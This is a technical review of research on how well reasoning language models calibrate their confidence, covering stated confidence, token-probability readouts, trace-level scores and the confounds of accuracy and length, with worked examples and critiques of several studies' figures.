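Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, all released between December 2024 and February 2025, on five benchmarks. Four were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge (school science), five subjects from the exam collection MMLU, StrategyQA (questions that need unstated intermediate steps) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The fifth, SimpleQA, has short factual questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once. Each model gave its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. They averaged the results over four prompts, which gave similar results. They don't report the number of questions per benchmark, so we can't calculate error margins for their results.

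All four models answered more than 90% of ARC-Challenge and MMLU questions correctly and looked well calibrated on both. On SimpleQA they answered less than 40% correctly and were poorly calibrated. Stated confidence was usually a multiple of five and often above 85%, even for wrong answers. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and Gemini and o3-mini were the worst. The study tested only reasoning models, so it can't show whether they are better or worse calibrated than other models.

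Mei and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning depth only on o3-mini and Claude. OpenAI's API offers low, medium and high reasoning effort for o3-mini. They estimated how many thinking tokens o3-mini used at each level, gave Claude matching budgets, and averaged the two models' results.

On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. Going from low to high effort on GPQA raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. Results on StrategyQA barely changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose by much more.

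The evidence for growing overconfidence therefore comes from SimpleQA and two other results. With all benchmarks pooled, the models stated 85–100% confidence more often at greater depth, and their answers in some of those bins, such as 90–95%, became less accurate. On questions that a model got wrong at every depth, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But completion rates fell with depth, especially on GPQA, because the models broke the required format more often, so the answers at different depths don't come from exactly the same questions.

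### A second pass over the trace

Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model can correct its confidence by reviewing its own work. They opened a new session, gave the model the question, the earlier reasoning and the answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The model could not change the answer. One prompt was neutral, another asked the model to find flaws, and a third asked for flaws without revealing the original confidence. For models whose API hides the trace, they instead supplied the reasoning the model had written in its reply, which may differ from the hidden trace.

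In one example, a model answered with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year is 1969. The review lowered the confidence to 20% because the date rested on guesses about the artists' biographies.

Across GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, the neutral prompt slightly worsened average ECE, while the two flaw-finding prompts improved it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Claude's calibration got worse, and the share of its answers at 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. On a chemistry question that o3-mini and Claude both got wrong, o3-mini's confidence dropped from 95% to 75% or 80% when it was asked for flaws, while Claude's rose from 90% to 95% under all three prompts.

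The improvement for o3-mini and R1 could have occurred without either model detecting its actual mistakes. A request for flaws may lower confidence in every answer, right or wrong, which alone would reduce the ECE of an overconfident model. The results fit this explanation fairly well. The gain was largest on SimpleQA, where the models are most often wrong, and the strictest prompt slightly worsened ECE on StrategyQA, where they are usually right. AUROC would help settle the question because a uniform drop in confidence would leave it unchanged, but Mei and colleagues don't report it.

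### Accuracy alone can change the calibration error

Suppose a model always states 90% confidence, and longer thinking raises its accuracy from 70% to 88%.

| | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Brier score after short thinking is $0.70(0.90-1)^2+0.30(0.90-0)^2=0.250$. After longer thinking, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the score is 0.106. ECE falls by nine tenths and the Brier score by more than half because the model's accuracy has moved closer to the 0.90 it always states, but its confidence is as uninformative as before. If accuracy rose to 97%, ECE would go back up to 0.07 because the model would then be underconfident.

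Mei and colleagues correlated accuracy with ECE across five benchmarks for each of four models, using 20 data points in all. The correlation was −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. They explain that if a model always states high confidence, its ECE falls as its accuracy rises. If the confidence is a constant $p$ above the accuracy $\bar{a}$, ECE is $p-\bar{a}$ and the correlation is exactly −1.

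However, a correlation of −1 does not prove that confidence is constant. If mean confidence were $0.3+0.7\bar{a}$ and every bin were overconfident, ECE would be $0.3-0.3\bar{a}$. The correlation would still be −1, even though confidence follows most of the change in accuracy. The slope of ECE against accuracy distinguishes the two cases, because it is −1 for constant confidence and −0.3 in this example. These correlations also compare easy benchmarks with hard ones, so they don't show what happens when a model thinks for longer about the same question.

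On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5 points. If confidence had stayed constant, ECE in an overconfident model would have fallen by about as much as accuracy rose. The smaller drop suggests that mean confidence rose by about 5 points, so the models became more confident even as their calibration improved.

The rise in confidence on persistently wrong answers is also hard to interpret. If the model in the example always stated its true accuracy, 70% after short thinking and 88% after long thinking, its ECE would be zero both times, but its confidence in wrong answers would rise by 18 points. We would also need to know how much confidence rose on the right answers. An equal rise would mean that the model became more confident across the board, while a smaller one would mean that it became worse at recognizing its mistakes.

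### Two studies of reasoning budgets

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model commits to a hypothesis early in its trace and then writes text that supports it, so confidence grows even when the hypothesis is wrong. They wrote 47 trick questions and ran them with three random seeds. They used prompts to set four reasoning budgets, from "Answer directly" to an instruction to try several approaches and check the work, then asked for a confidence from 0 to 1 in a follow-up message. Only Llama-3.1-8B, a small ordinary model, ran at all four budgets. Mean confidence in the table is accuracy plus the published gap.

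| Budget | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The published ECE values can't be right. ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence $\bar{p}$ and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m w_m\,|a_m-p_m|\;\ge\;\Big|\sum_m w_m(a_m-p_m)\Big|=|\bar{a}-\bar{p}|$$

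With no reasoning, ECE must be at least 0.493, more than ten times the published value. The argument that calibration is worst at a light budget fails because it depends on the published ECE figures.

Despite the paper's subtitle, *How Chain-of-Thought Budgets Induce Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, overconfidence was greatest with no reasoning and half as large at the heaviest budget. Confidence stayed near 1 throughout, as in the constant-confidence example, so the drop in overconfidence came almost entirely from higher accuracy. The large increase in accuracy also shows that the model often abandoned a wrong first hypothesis.

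Even the gaps are weak evidence, because the 1,368 calls to the study's two models produced only 574 usable answers to the trick questions. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that uncertain replies were probably more likely to be unusable, for example because the model hedged in words instead of giving a number. The share of usable replies may also have differed between budgets.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) controlled the thinking budget more closely, varying it from 0 to 24,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model read 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and predicted whether experts had assigned each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. Its labels were 6% too high on average without thinking and 21.3% too high at 384 tokens. A second test, with 1,053 entries on cancer hazards, showed a similar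 rise. Because these labels are the model's answers, the experiment shows that some thinking budgets made Gemini overstate the experts' certainty, but it doesn't show how confident Gemini was in its own predictions.

### Different training on the same base models

Comparisons between reasoning and ordinary models often mix the effect of training with differences in the underlying model. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, reduced this problem by comparing models built on the same Qwen2.5 base, at 14 and 32 billion parameters. At each size they tested an ordinary instruction-tuned model, an R1-Distill model fine-tuned mainly on traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, and a version of that R1-Distill model trained further with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used coding problems for the smaller model (DeepCoder) and maths problems for the larger one (Skywork).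 They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1.

The questions came from AIME, a maths competition (60 problems, five runs each), GPQA-Diamond (198 questions), SuperGPQA (1,500), a reasoning test from LiveBench (150, five runs each) and two factual benchmarks. Models gave their answer and confidence in the same reply. These are some of the results for the 32-billion-parameter models:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
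|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.752 | 0.849 | 0.695 |
| AIME | R1-Distill | 0.657 | 0.240 | 0.897 | 0.813 |
| AIME | Skywork | 0.513 | 0.183 | 0.696 | 0.928 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.805 | 0.603 |
| GPQA-Diamond | R1-Distill | 0.626 | 0.217 | 0.843 | 0.798 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Skywork | 0.636 | 0.174 | 0.810 | 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.312 | 0.446 | 0.758 | 0.644 |
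| SuperGPQA | R1-Distill | 0.481 | 0.352 | 0.833 | 0.659 |
| SuperGPQA | Skywork | 0.504 | 0.298 | 0.802 | 0.665 |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Otherwise, that sum is an upper limit on its mean confidence. By this estimate, R1-Distill was slightly more confident than Qwen2.5-Instruct on all three benchmarks, so its lower ECE came entirely from getting more questions right.

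The change in AUROC varied by benchmark. It rose sharply on GPQA-Diamond, where R1-Distill was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It barely changed on SuperGPQA, which has by far the most distinct questions. The AIME figures are less reliable because there are only 60 problems, and Qwen2.5-Instruct was right in only about 29 of its 300 attempts.

Accuracy cannot explain why Skywork had a lower ECE and a much higher AUROC than R1-Distill on AIME, because Skywork was less accurate. Its mean confidence was apparently about 20 points lower. It is odd that further training on maths reduced accuracy on a maths test, so this result needs replication.

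Distillation made calibration worse at both model sizes on the factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and FreshQA. At 32 billion parameters, ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.623 to 0.702. But the models could decline to answer, and Zeng and colleagues scored calibration only on attempted questions. Qwen2.5-Instruct declined 2,492 questions across the two benchmarks and R1-Distill declined only 76, so their raw scores cover very different sets of questions.

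Zeng and colleagues therefore also compared the questions that all models of one size had attempted. At 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill were almost equally accurate on these questions (17.4% and 17.5%), but ECE was 0.591 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 0.640 for R1-Distill. This difference of about 0.05 is the clearest evidence in these studies that training on reasoning traces can raise overconfidence, because the questions were the same and accuracy was almost the same. Skywork's ECE was 0.600, so reinforcement learning seems to have undone most of the increase.

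On the questions both models attempted, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's and its ECE was 18 points lower, which implies that its mean confidence was about 11 points lower. R1 is much larger than the distilled models, but its training also differs, so we can't attribute the improvement to size alone.

### Why the favourable and unfavourable results can both be right

The studies use different baselines. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues compared high effort with low effort in the same reasoning model. A model could be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart at every effort level and still lose some of that advantage at high effort. Zeng and colleagues looked at traces whose length the model chose, and found that longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, probably in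 part because harder questions lead to longer traces. This correlation doesn't show how a larger thinking budget would affect confidence on a given question.

The tasks matter just as much. Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues tested the same two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill, and got opposite results on factual questions. Yoon and colleagues used TriviaQA, where R1-Distill was right 73% of the time. Zeng and colleagues used SimpleQA, where it was right 7% of the time. A model that rarely states less than 55% confidence, as Yoon and colleagues observed, can be well calibrated on TriviaQA but is bound to be badly overconfident on SimpleQA.

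Longer thinking can also lower a model's confidence on hard tasks. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used tasks with several correct solutions and measured recall, or how many of those solutions a model found. As the tasks became more complex, models with short chains of reasoning stayed confident while their recall fell. With long chains, confidence fell as well.

Finally, the studies asked for confidence in different ways. Yoon and colleagues had the reasoning models assess their confidence at the end of the trace, using labelled classes. Zeng and colleagues always asked for a number, either in the same reply as the answer or in a second round. The choice had a large effect on ECE:

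| Benchmark | Model | Same reply | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.752 | 0.289 |
| AIME | R1-Distill-32B | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 | 0.167 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.623 | 0.506 |
| SimpleQA | R1-Distill-32B | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| SimpleQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.324 | 0.551 |

On AIME, asking for confidence in a second round removed about four fifths of the difference between Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1 was far better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct when the models gave their confidence in the same reply as the answer, but slightly worse when they gave it in the second round. One possible reason is that the software dropped the first trace before the second round, so the reasoning model had to rate its answer without seeing the work behind it.

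### Separating confidence from accuracy

The simplest control is to report mean confidence and accuracy separately, along with AUROC. In the constant-confidence example, this would show that only accuracy had changed. A Brier score should also be reported with its baseline, $\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$. In the example, the baseline falls from 0.210 to 0.1056, which accounts for most of the score's improvement from 0.250 to 0.106.

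A stricter control keeps only the questions on which the model gives the same answer at every reasoning depth, whether right or wrong. Accuracy on that set cannot change, so any change in ECE must come from the stated confidence. Mei and colleagues' analysis of persistently wrong answers covers part of this set, and adding the persistently right answers would complete it. The control would still leave out questions on which thinking changed the answer.

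*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a set of 808 questions on which extra thinking can barely improve accuracy. Each question gives a person's sex and the age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. Even the best possible guesses would score only 56.8% on average, so there is little room for one model to be more accurate than another.

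Five reasoning models averaged 54.2% accuracy, and six ordinary chat models averaged 52.8%. That difference is far too small to explain the gap in mean ECE, which was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Mean confidence was 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence to difficulty better, with a correlation between stated confidence and true probability of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

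The two groups contain different models, with reasoning models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 in one and models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in the other. The reasoning models may be better calibrated because they are newer or larger, a problem that Zeng and colleagues partly avoided. LifeEval is also unusually favourable to explicit reasoning, because a model that remembers the life tables can calculate the right confidence. Michael and colleagues preregistered the study, but they would need to run the same model with thinking switched on and off to show how much of the difference comes from thinking.

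## Token probabilities after a long trace

Michael and colleagues also preregistered a calibration analysis based on token probabilities, which would have compared the probability of the chosen option with the right answer, as they did for stated confidence. They moved it to an appendix because their prompts had the models reason before answering. If the reasoning contains "therefore the answer should be: C", the token "C" becomes very likely whether or not C is correct.

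The appendix covers GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, whose token probabilities tended to be higher than their stated confidence. None of these is a reasoning model, and several of the prompts limited the reasoning to 100 words. Reasoning models usually work out their full answer before the answer tokens begin, so the problem should be at least as serious for these models.

### One trace or the average over traces

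An answer-token probability read after a trace is $p(y\mid x,z)$, which is easy to mistake for $p(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to the question at all. The model writes trace $z$ and then answers $y$ with probability $p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$. Adding this up over all traces gives the average of $p(y\mid x,z)$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\big[p(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

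Nobody can list every possible trace, but $M$ sampled traces give an estimate:

$$\hat{p}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,z_i)$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) treats the trace as a hidden variable in the same way. It points out that an answer can be likely overall because many traces support it, even if no single trace is likely.

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and we sample ten traces. Six end in A and four end in B, and after each trace the model puts 0.99 on the answer it reached. The token readout is 0.99 every time. But the four traces that end in B leave only 0.01 for A, so the averaged probability of A is

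$$\hat{p}(A\mid x)=\frac{6\times0.99+4\times0.01}{10}=0.598$$

Agreement among the ten traces is almost the same, at 0.6. If A is correct, only six of the ten answers are right at 99% confidence, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 39 points.

We need to average the probability of the same answer across all traces. If we average each trace's probability for its own answer, we get 0.99 again, and the average no longer reflects the disagreement between traces.

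We can also work out how much of the uncertainty the token readout misses. The total uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, has two parts:

$$H(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\big[H(Y\mid x,z)\big]+I(Y;Z\mid x)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after a trace. The second, the mutual information between answer and trace, is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which trace the model will write. In the example, the total is 0.972 bits, of which only 0.081 remain after a trace. A readout from one trace can't measure the other 92%.

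The averaged probability is the probability that the model answers A. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so this probability isn't necessarily the right confidence either.

### Where in the trace the probability rises

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured a model's confidence after every sentence of a trace. Like Yoon and colleagues, they cut the trace at each point and forced an answer. They then read the probability of the most likely next token. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on maths, logic and graduate-level science.

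The probability usually jumped in a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the largest one-sentence increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came, on average, 13–23% of the way through the trace for Gemma and 43–68% for gpt-oss, depending on the dataset. The probability then stayed high until the end, so a reading taken after the full trace comes long after most of the uncertainty has gone.

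The choice of traces favours this result. Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model could answer correctly without a trace, and traces that raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This guarantees a large increase in that probability, but not that the increase happens in one sentence. Most of the remaining traces reached the right answer, so we need other evidence for traces that reached a wrong one.

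Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, show how extreme the final probabilities can be. They tested five small models on three sets of maths word problems. These are the results for the two reasoning models:

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | 1 − accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.018 |
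| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.302 | 0.219 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.631 | 0.556 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SVAMP | 0.728 | 0.272 | 0.242 | 0.127 |

For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the ECE of the answer-token probability equals the error rate to three decimals on every dataset, as it would if the model gave every answer a probability of 1. The largest gap in any bin also equals the average gap, so the answers almost certainly all fell into one bin. The readout is saturated, meaning that it has reached its upper limit and varies too little to be useful. R1-Distill is less extreme, with a mean probability of roughly 0.95 to 0.97.

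Ma and colleagues tried to recover some uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. They kept the trace fixed and randomly switched off parts of the network while the model predicted the answer tokens. This lowered Qwen3-8B-Thinking's ECE on GSMHard to 0.028, but they had to tune the dropout rate for each model and dataset. The method also still depends on one trace, so it would not reveal the conflict between A and B.

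### Evidence that reasoning raises the probability

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models without reasoning training on more than 15,000 MMLU questions. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning in at least three steps. After reasoning, all seven put a higher average probability on the option they chose, and ECE rose for five of them. ECE fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but reasoning had also made the models more accurate.

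To remove the effect of accuracy, they kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option both times. ECE then rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

The probability rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. This may partly be a ceiling effect, because right answers started closer to 1 and had less room to rise. The probability can rise even when the reasoning doesn't support the answer. In one example, a model argued that bradycardia is a symptom of anaphylaxis and then chose it as the option that is not a symptom. That answer was correct, and its probability was about 10 points higher than without the reasoning.

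Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied the same problem in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran four models on four datasets, with and without a prompt to think step by step. Reasoning made the ECE of the answer-token probability worse in 13 of the 16 combinations, while agreement became better calibrated in all 16. These are the answer-token results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

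| Dataset | Reasoning | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (maths) | No | 0.636 | 0.214 | 0.850 | 0.432 |
| MathVista (maths) | Yes | 0.704 | 0.224 | 0.928 | 0.219 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | No | 0.381 | 0.485 | 0.866 | 0.450 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | Yes | 0.460 | 0.525 | 0.985 | 0.123 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | No | 0.559 | 0.199 | 0.758 | 0.525 |
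| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | Yes | 0.521 | 0.270 | 0.791 | 0.241 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | No | 0.793 | 0.061 | 0.854 | 0.710 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | Yes | 0.762 | 0.170 | 0.932 | 0.231 |

With accuracy plus ECE again as an estimate of mean confidence, confidence rose on all four datasets, including the two on which accuracy fell.

The rejection ratio measures discrimination by discarding the least confident answers first and comparing the resulting drop in errors with the best possible drop. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Reasoning lowered the ratio by at least half on MMMU-Pro, OK-VQA and Oxford Pets, and by almost half on MathVista. A version of the model trained to reason scored 0.011 on MathVista, although it answered 80% of the questions correctly.

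Welch and colleagues attribute this to what they call implicit answer conditioning, in which the trace reaches a conclusion that makes the answer tokens easy to predict. They found that the more often the final answer appeared in a trace, the higher its probability was, even among wrong answers. Trace length can't explain the higher probabilities, because longer traces tended to have lower ones.

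To test whether the mentions cause the increase, they took 3,900 OK-VQA traces that named the answer and replaced every mention with a mask. They then read the probability of the same answer again, so accuracy could not change. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, masking the answer helped much less, raising the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. This may be because a worked calculation can determine the answer even when the number itself is missing.

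They also tracked the probability of the final answer along MathVista traces. It rose at nearly the same rate whether the final answer was right or wrong, so it saturates for wrong answers too. This explains the overconfidence but not the worse ranking, since adding the same amount to every score would leave the order unchanged. The ranking probably gets worse because the increase varies between traces for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how often they repeat the answer.

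In a more extreme test, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer repeatedly within one conversation, with all its earlier text still in context. They ran this on 200 MathVista questions and recorded the summed log-probability of the answer tokens in each round. It was clearly below zero in the first round and close to zero from the second round on. A log-probability of zero corresponds to a probability of 1, so one earlier round was enough to make the model look almost certain. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the model repeating itself, not to better answers. Copying an earlier answer is easier than anything the model does in an ordinary trace, so the test shows how strong the effect can become rather than its usual size.

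A higher log-probability for the answer can even predict that the answer is wrong. Althoubi found this in Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on. When the same weights were run with thinking off, a higher log-probability predicted that the answer was right.

### Scores over the whole trace

If the answer tokens no longer carry much uncertainty, the tokens of the trace still might. The simplest score uses the probability $p_i$ of each of the $n$ tokens the model wrote and takes their geometric mean, called the length-normalised likelihood:

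$$L=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)^{1/n}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

Ma and colleagues found that this score had a lower ECE over the whole trace than over the answer tokens alone in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. They recommend whole-trace scores as a default when only one trace is available.

If their score had been 0.94 for every Qwen3-8B-Thinking answer, its ECE would have been 0.018 on GSM8K, 0.130 on GSMHard and 0.032 on SVAMP, close to the published values of 0.018, 0.128 and 0.033. The average score therefore seems to stay near 0.94 however hard the dataset is, and it beats the answer-token probability mainly because 0.94 is closer to the model's accuracy than 1 is. For R1-Distill, a constant score of 0.87 also comes fairly close to the published values.

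The score can still carry some information about individual answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, Ma and colleagues show that average token probabilities rise towards the end of correct traces and fall towards the end of incorrect ones. But the differences are small, and averaging over a long trace dilutes them. In a trace of 1,000 tokens that each have a probability of 0.95, changing one token to 0.05 lowers the score only from 0.950 to 0.947, even though that token may be where the argument went wrong.

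The windowed scores in *Deep Think with Confidence* are meant to catch such local drops. Fu and colleagues used them to choose which traces count in a vote. From 512 traces per problem, they kept the 10% with the highest confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. On 30 competition problems, this raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9%, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%, and barely changed Qwen3-32B's.

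Althoubi tested seven ways of using confidence in a vote across eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. But that study sampled only eight traces per question, so it couldn't test a rule that keeps the best tenth of several hundred. Scores only need to rank traces usefully to be used for choosing which ones vote, so neither study tests whether the scores are calibrated.

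### Whether the scores just measure length

*U-Space* pooled three models and found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. A confidence score that depends on length could therefore predict correctness only because it tracks length.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, checked this for one of the windowed scores, the average confidence in the 2,048-token window where a trace's confidence is lowest. Mallappa used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, with 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 and 300 GSM8K problems, and compared right and wrong traces only within the same problem so that differences in problem difficulty could not affect the AUROC.

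To remove length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the trace's length and kept what the line could not explain. For trace $j$ of problem $i$, with score $s_{ij}$ and log length $\ell_{ij}$, this is

$$r_{ij}=(s_{ij}-\bar{s}_i)-\beta(\ell_{ij}-\bar{\ell}_i)$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ and $\bar{\ell}_i$ are averages over the problem's traces and $\beta$ is one slope for the whole dataset.

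| Score | MATH-500 AUROC | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did better than the confidence score on MATH-500 and about as well on GSM8K. With length removed, the confidence score was no better than chance on either dataset.

Part of the reason is statistical. A longer trace has more windows, and the lowest of many values tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. If each token's confidence fluctuated independently, averaging over 2,048 tokens would shrink the fluctuations about 45-fold ($\sqrt{2048}$), and the number of windows would hardly matter. In practice, confidence drifts slowly over long stretches, so averaging doesn't remove the drift.

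Mallappa tested this explanation within single traces. As the scored portion of a MATH-500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of its lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the token confidences, which removes the slow drift, reduced that drop to 0.15. In an artificial signal with the same drift but otherwise random values, the lowest window fell by 1.10, so the drift alone can produce the effect.

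This is strong evidence that the lowest-window score depends on length for reasons unrelated to correctness, but weaker evidence that token confidence contains nothing useful. A model may write a longer trace because it is uncertain, in which case controlling for length also removes some information about its uncertainty. The MATH-500 result comes from only 31 problems that had both right and wrong answers, and its interval runs from 0.372 to 0.607. Many traces, including 75% of those on GSM8K, were shorter than one window, so their score is a plain average over the whole trace. Mallappa notes that the larger models and harder problems in *Deep Think with Confidence* might behave differently.

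Trace length can affect other scores differently. *U-Space* lengthened traces without adding information that should change the model's certainty, yet some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, depending on how they combined the tokens. Any trace-based score should therefore be reported with the AUROC of trace length alone as a baseline.

### How uncertainty changes along the trace

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured uncertainty about the answer after each step $k$ of a trace by having the model complete the solution five times and computing the entropy $H_k$ of the five answers. At an early step, $H_k$ is close to the uncertainty averaged over all traces, and by the last step it is the uncertainty that remains after that particular trace.

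Zhao called a trace monotone if its entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. On 300 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's monotone traces reached the right answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for its other traces. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness (correlation −0.06).

The second result makes sense, because on average uncertainty about the answer can only fall as the model writes more of the trace $z$:

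$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y\mid x,z_{\le k+1})\mid x,z_{\le k}\big]\le H(Y\mid x,z_{\le k})$$

A trace ends with low entropy whether it settles on a right or a wrong answer. Grünefeld and colleagues found that average uncertainty falls similarly along both kinds of trace.

A rise in entropy means that the latest step reopened a question that had seemed settled. But longer traces have more chances for such a rise, so monotonicity partly depends on length. Trace length ranked answers as well as monotonicity did across all rejection thresholds. In a separate model that controlled for length and for agreement across three samples, monotone traces still had about 2.4 times the odds of being right.

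The gap was smaller on the full GSM8K test set (93.2% against 81.7%) and larger on MATH-500 (63.7% against 30.4%). The two GSM8K runs are hard to compare because overall accuracy was 63% on the sample of 300 and about 90% on the full set. That difference is far bigger than random sampling would produce, so something else in the set-up probably changed. The models were small, ordinary ones that wrote short solutions, and Zhao has not shown that the pattern holds over thousands of tokens.

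### Which scores are probabilities

| Score | What it is |
|---|---|
| Answer-token probability after one trace | Probability that the model writes this answer, given this trace |
| Answer-token probability averaged over traces | Probability that the model gives this answer to the question |
| Length-normalised likelihood | Typical probability of one token, between 0 and 1 |
| Average or windowed token confidence | A score for ranking, with no upper limit |
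| Trace length | A score for ranking |
| Number of rises in entropy | A score for ranking |

Only the two answer-token scores are probabilities of an answer, and neither is the probability that the answer is correct. The ECE of the other scores depends on the formula used to convert them to confidence values.

Zhao's study shows this unintentionally. It converted the average log-probability of a trace's first step into a confidence in several ways that all rank the answers identically. One formula put every answer between 0.802 and 0.818 and had an ECE of 0.186. Another put every answer between 0.475 and 0.500 and had an ECE of 0.133. The second formula had a lower ECE only because its values were closer to the actual accuracy of 63%.

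The same study reports that the first formula's ECE rises from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, and describes this as calibration getting worse as reasoning progresses. But Zhao notes that mean confidence barely changed. Each step is labeled by whether the final answer is correct, so a trace's label can't change from step to step either. The set of traces does change, because only some have eight steps. The higher ECE probably means the model was less accurate on problems that took more steps.

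Fitting the formula to held-out answers avoids an arbitrary choice, but the fitted map may not work on other questions. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which can fit any map that never reverses the order of the scores. On GSMHard, it cut the answer-token ECE of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 0.298 to 0.077. Applying a map fitted on GSMHard to the same model's answers on GSM8K raised ECE by 0.242 from a starting value of 0.062. The model is right 70% of the time on GSMHard and 94% on GSM8K, and nearly all of its raw scores are close to 1 on both. With so little variation in the scores, the map can capture little more than the accuracy on the dataset used to fit it.

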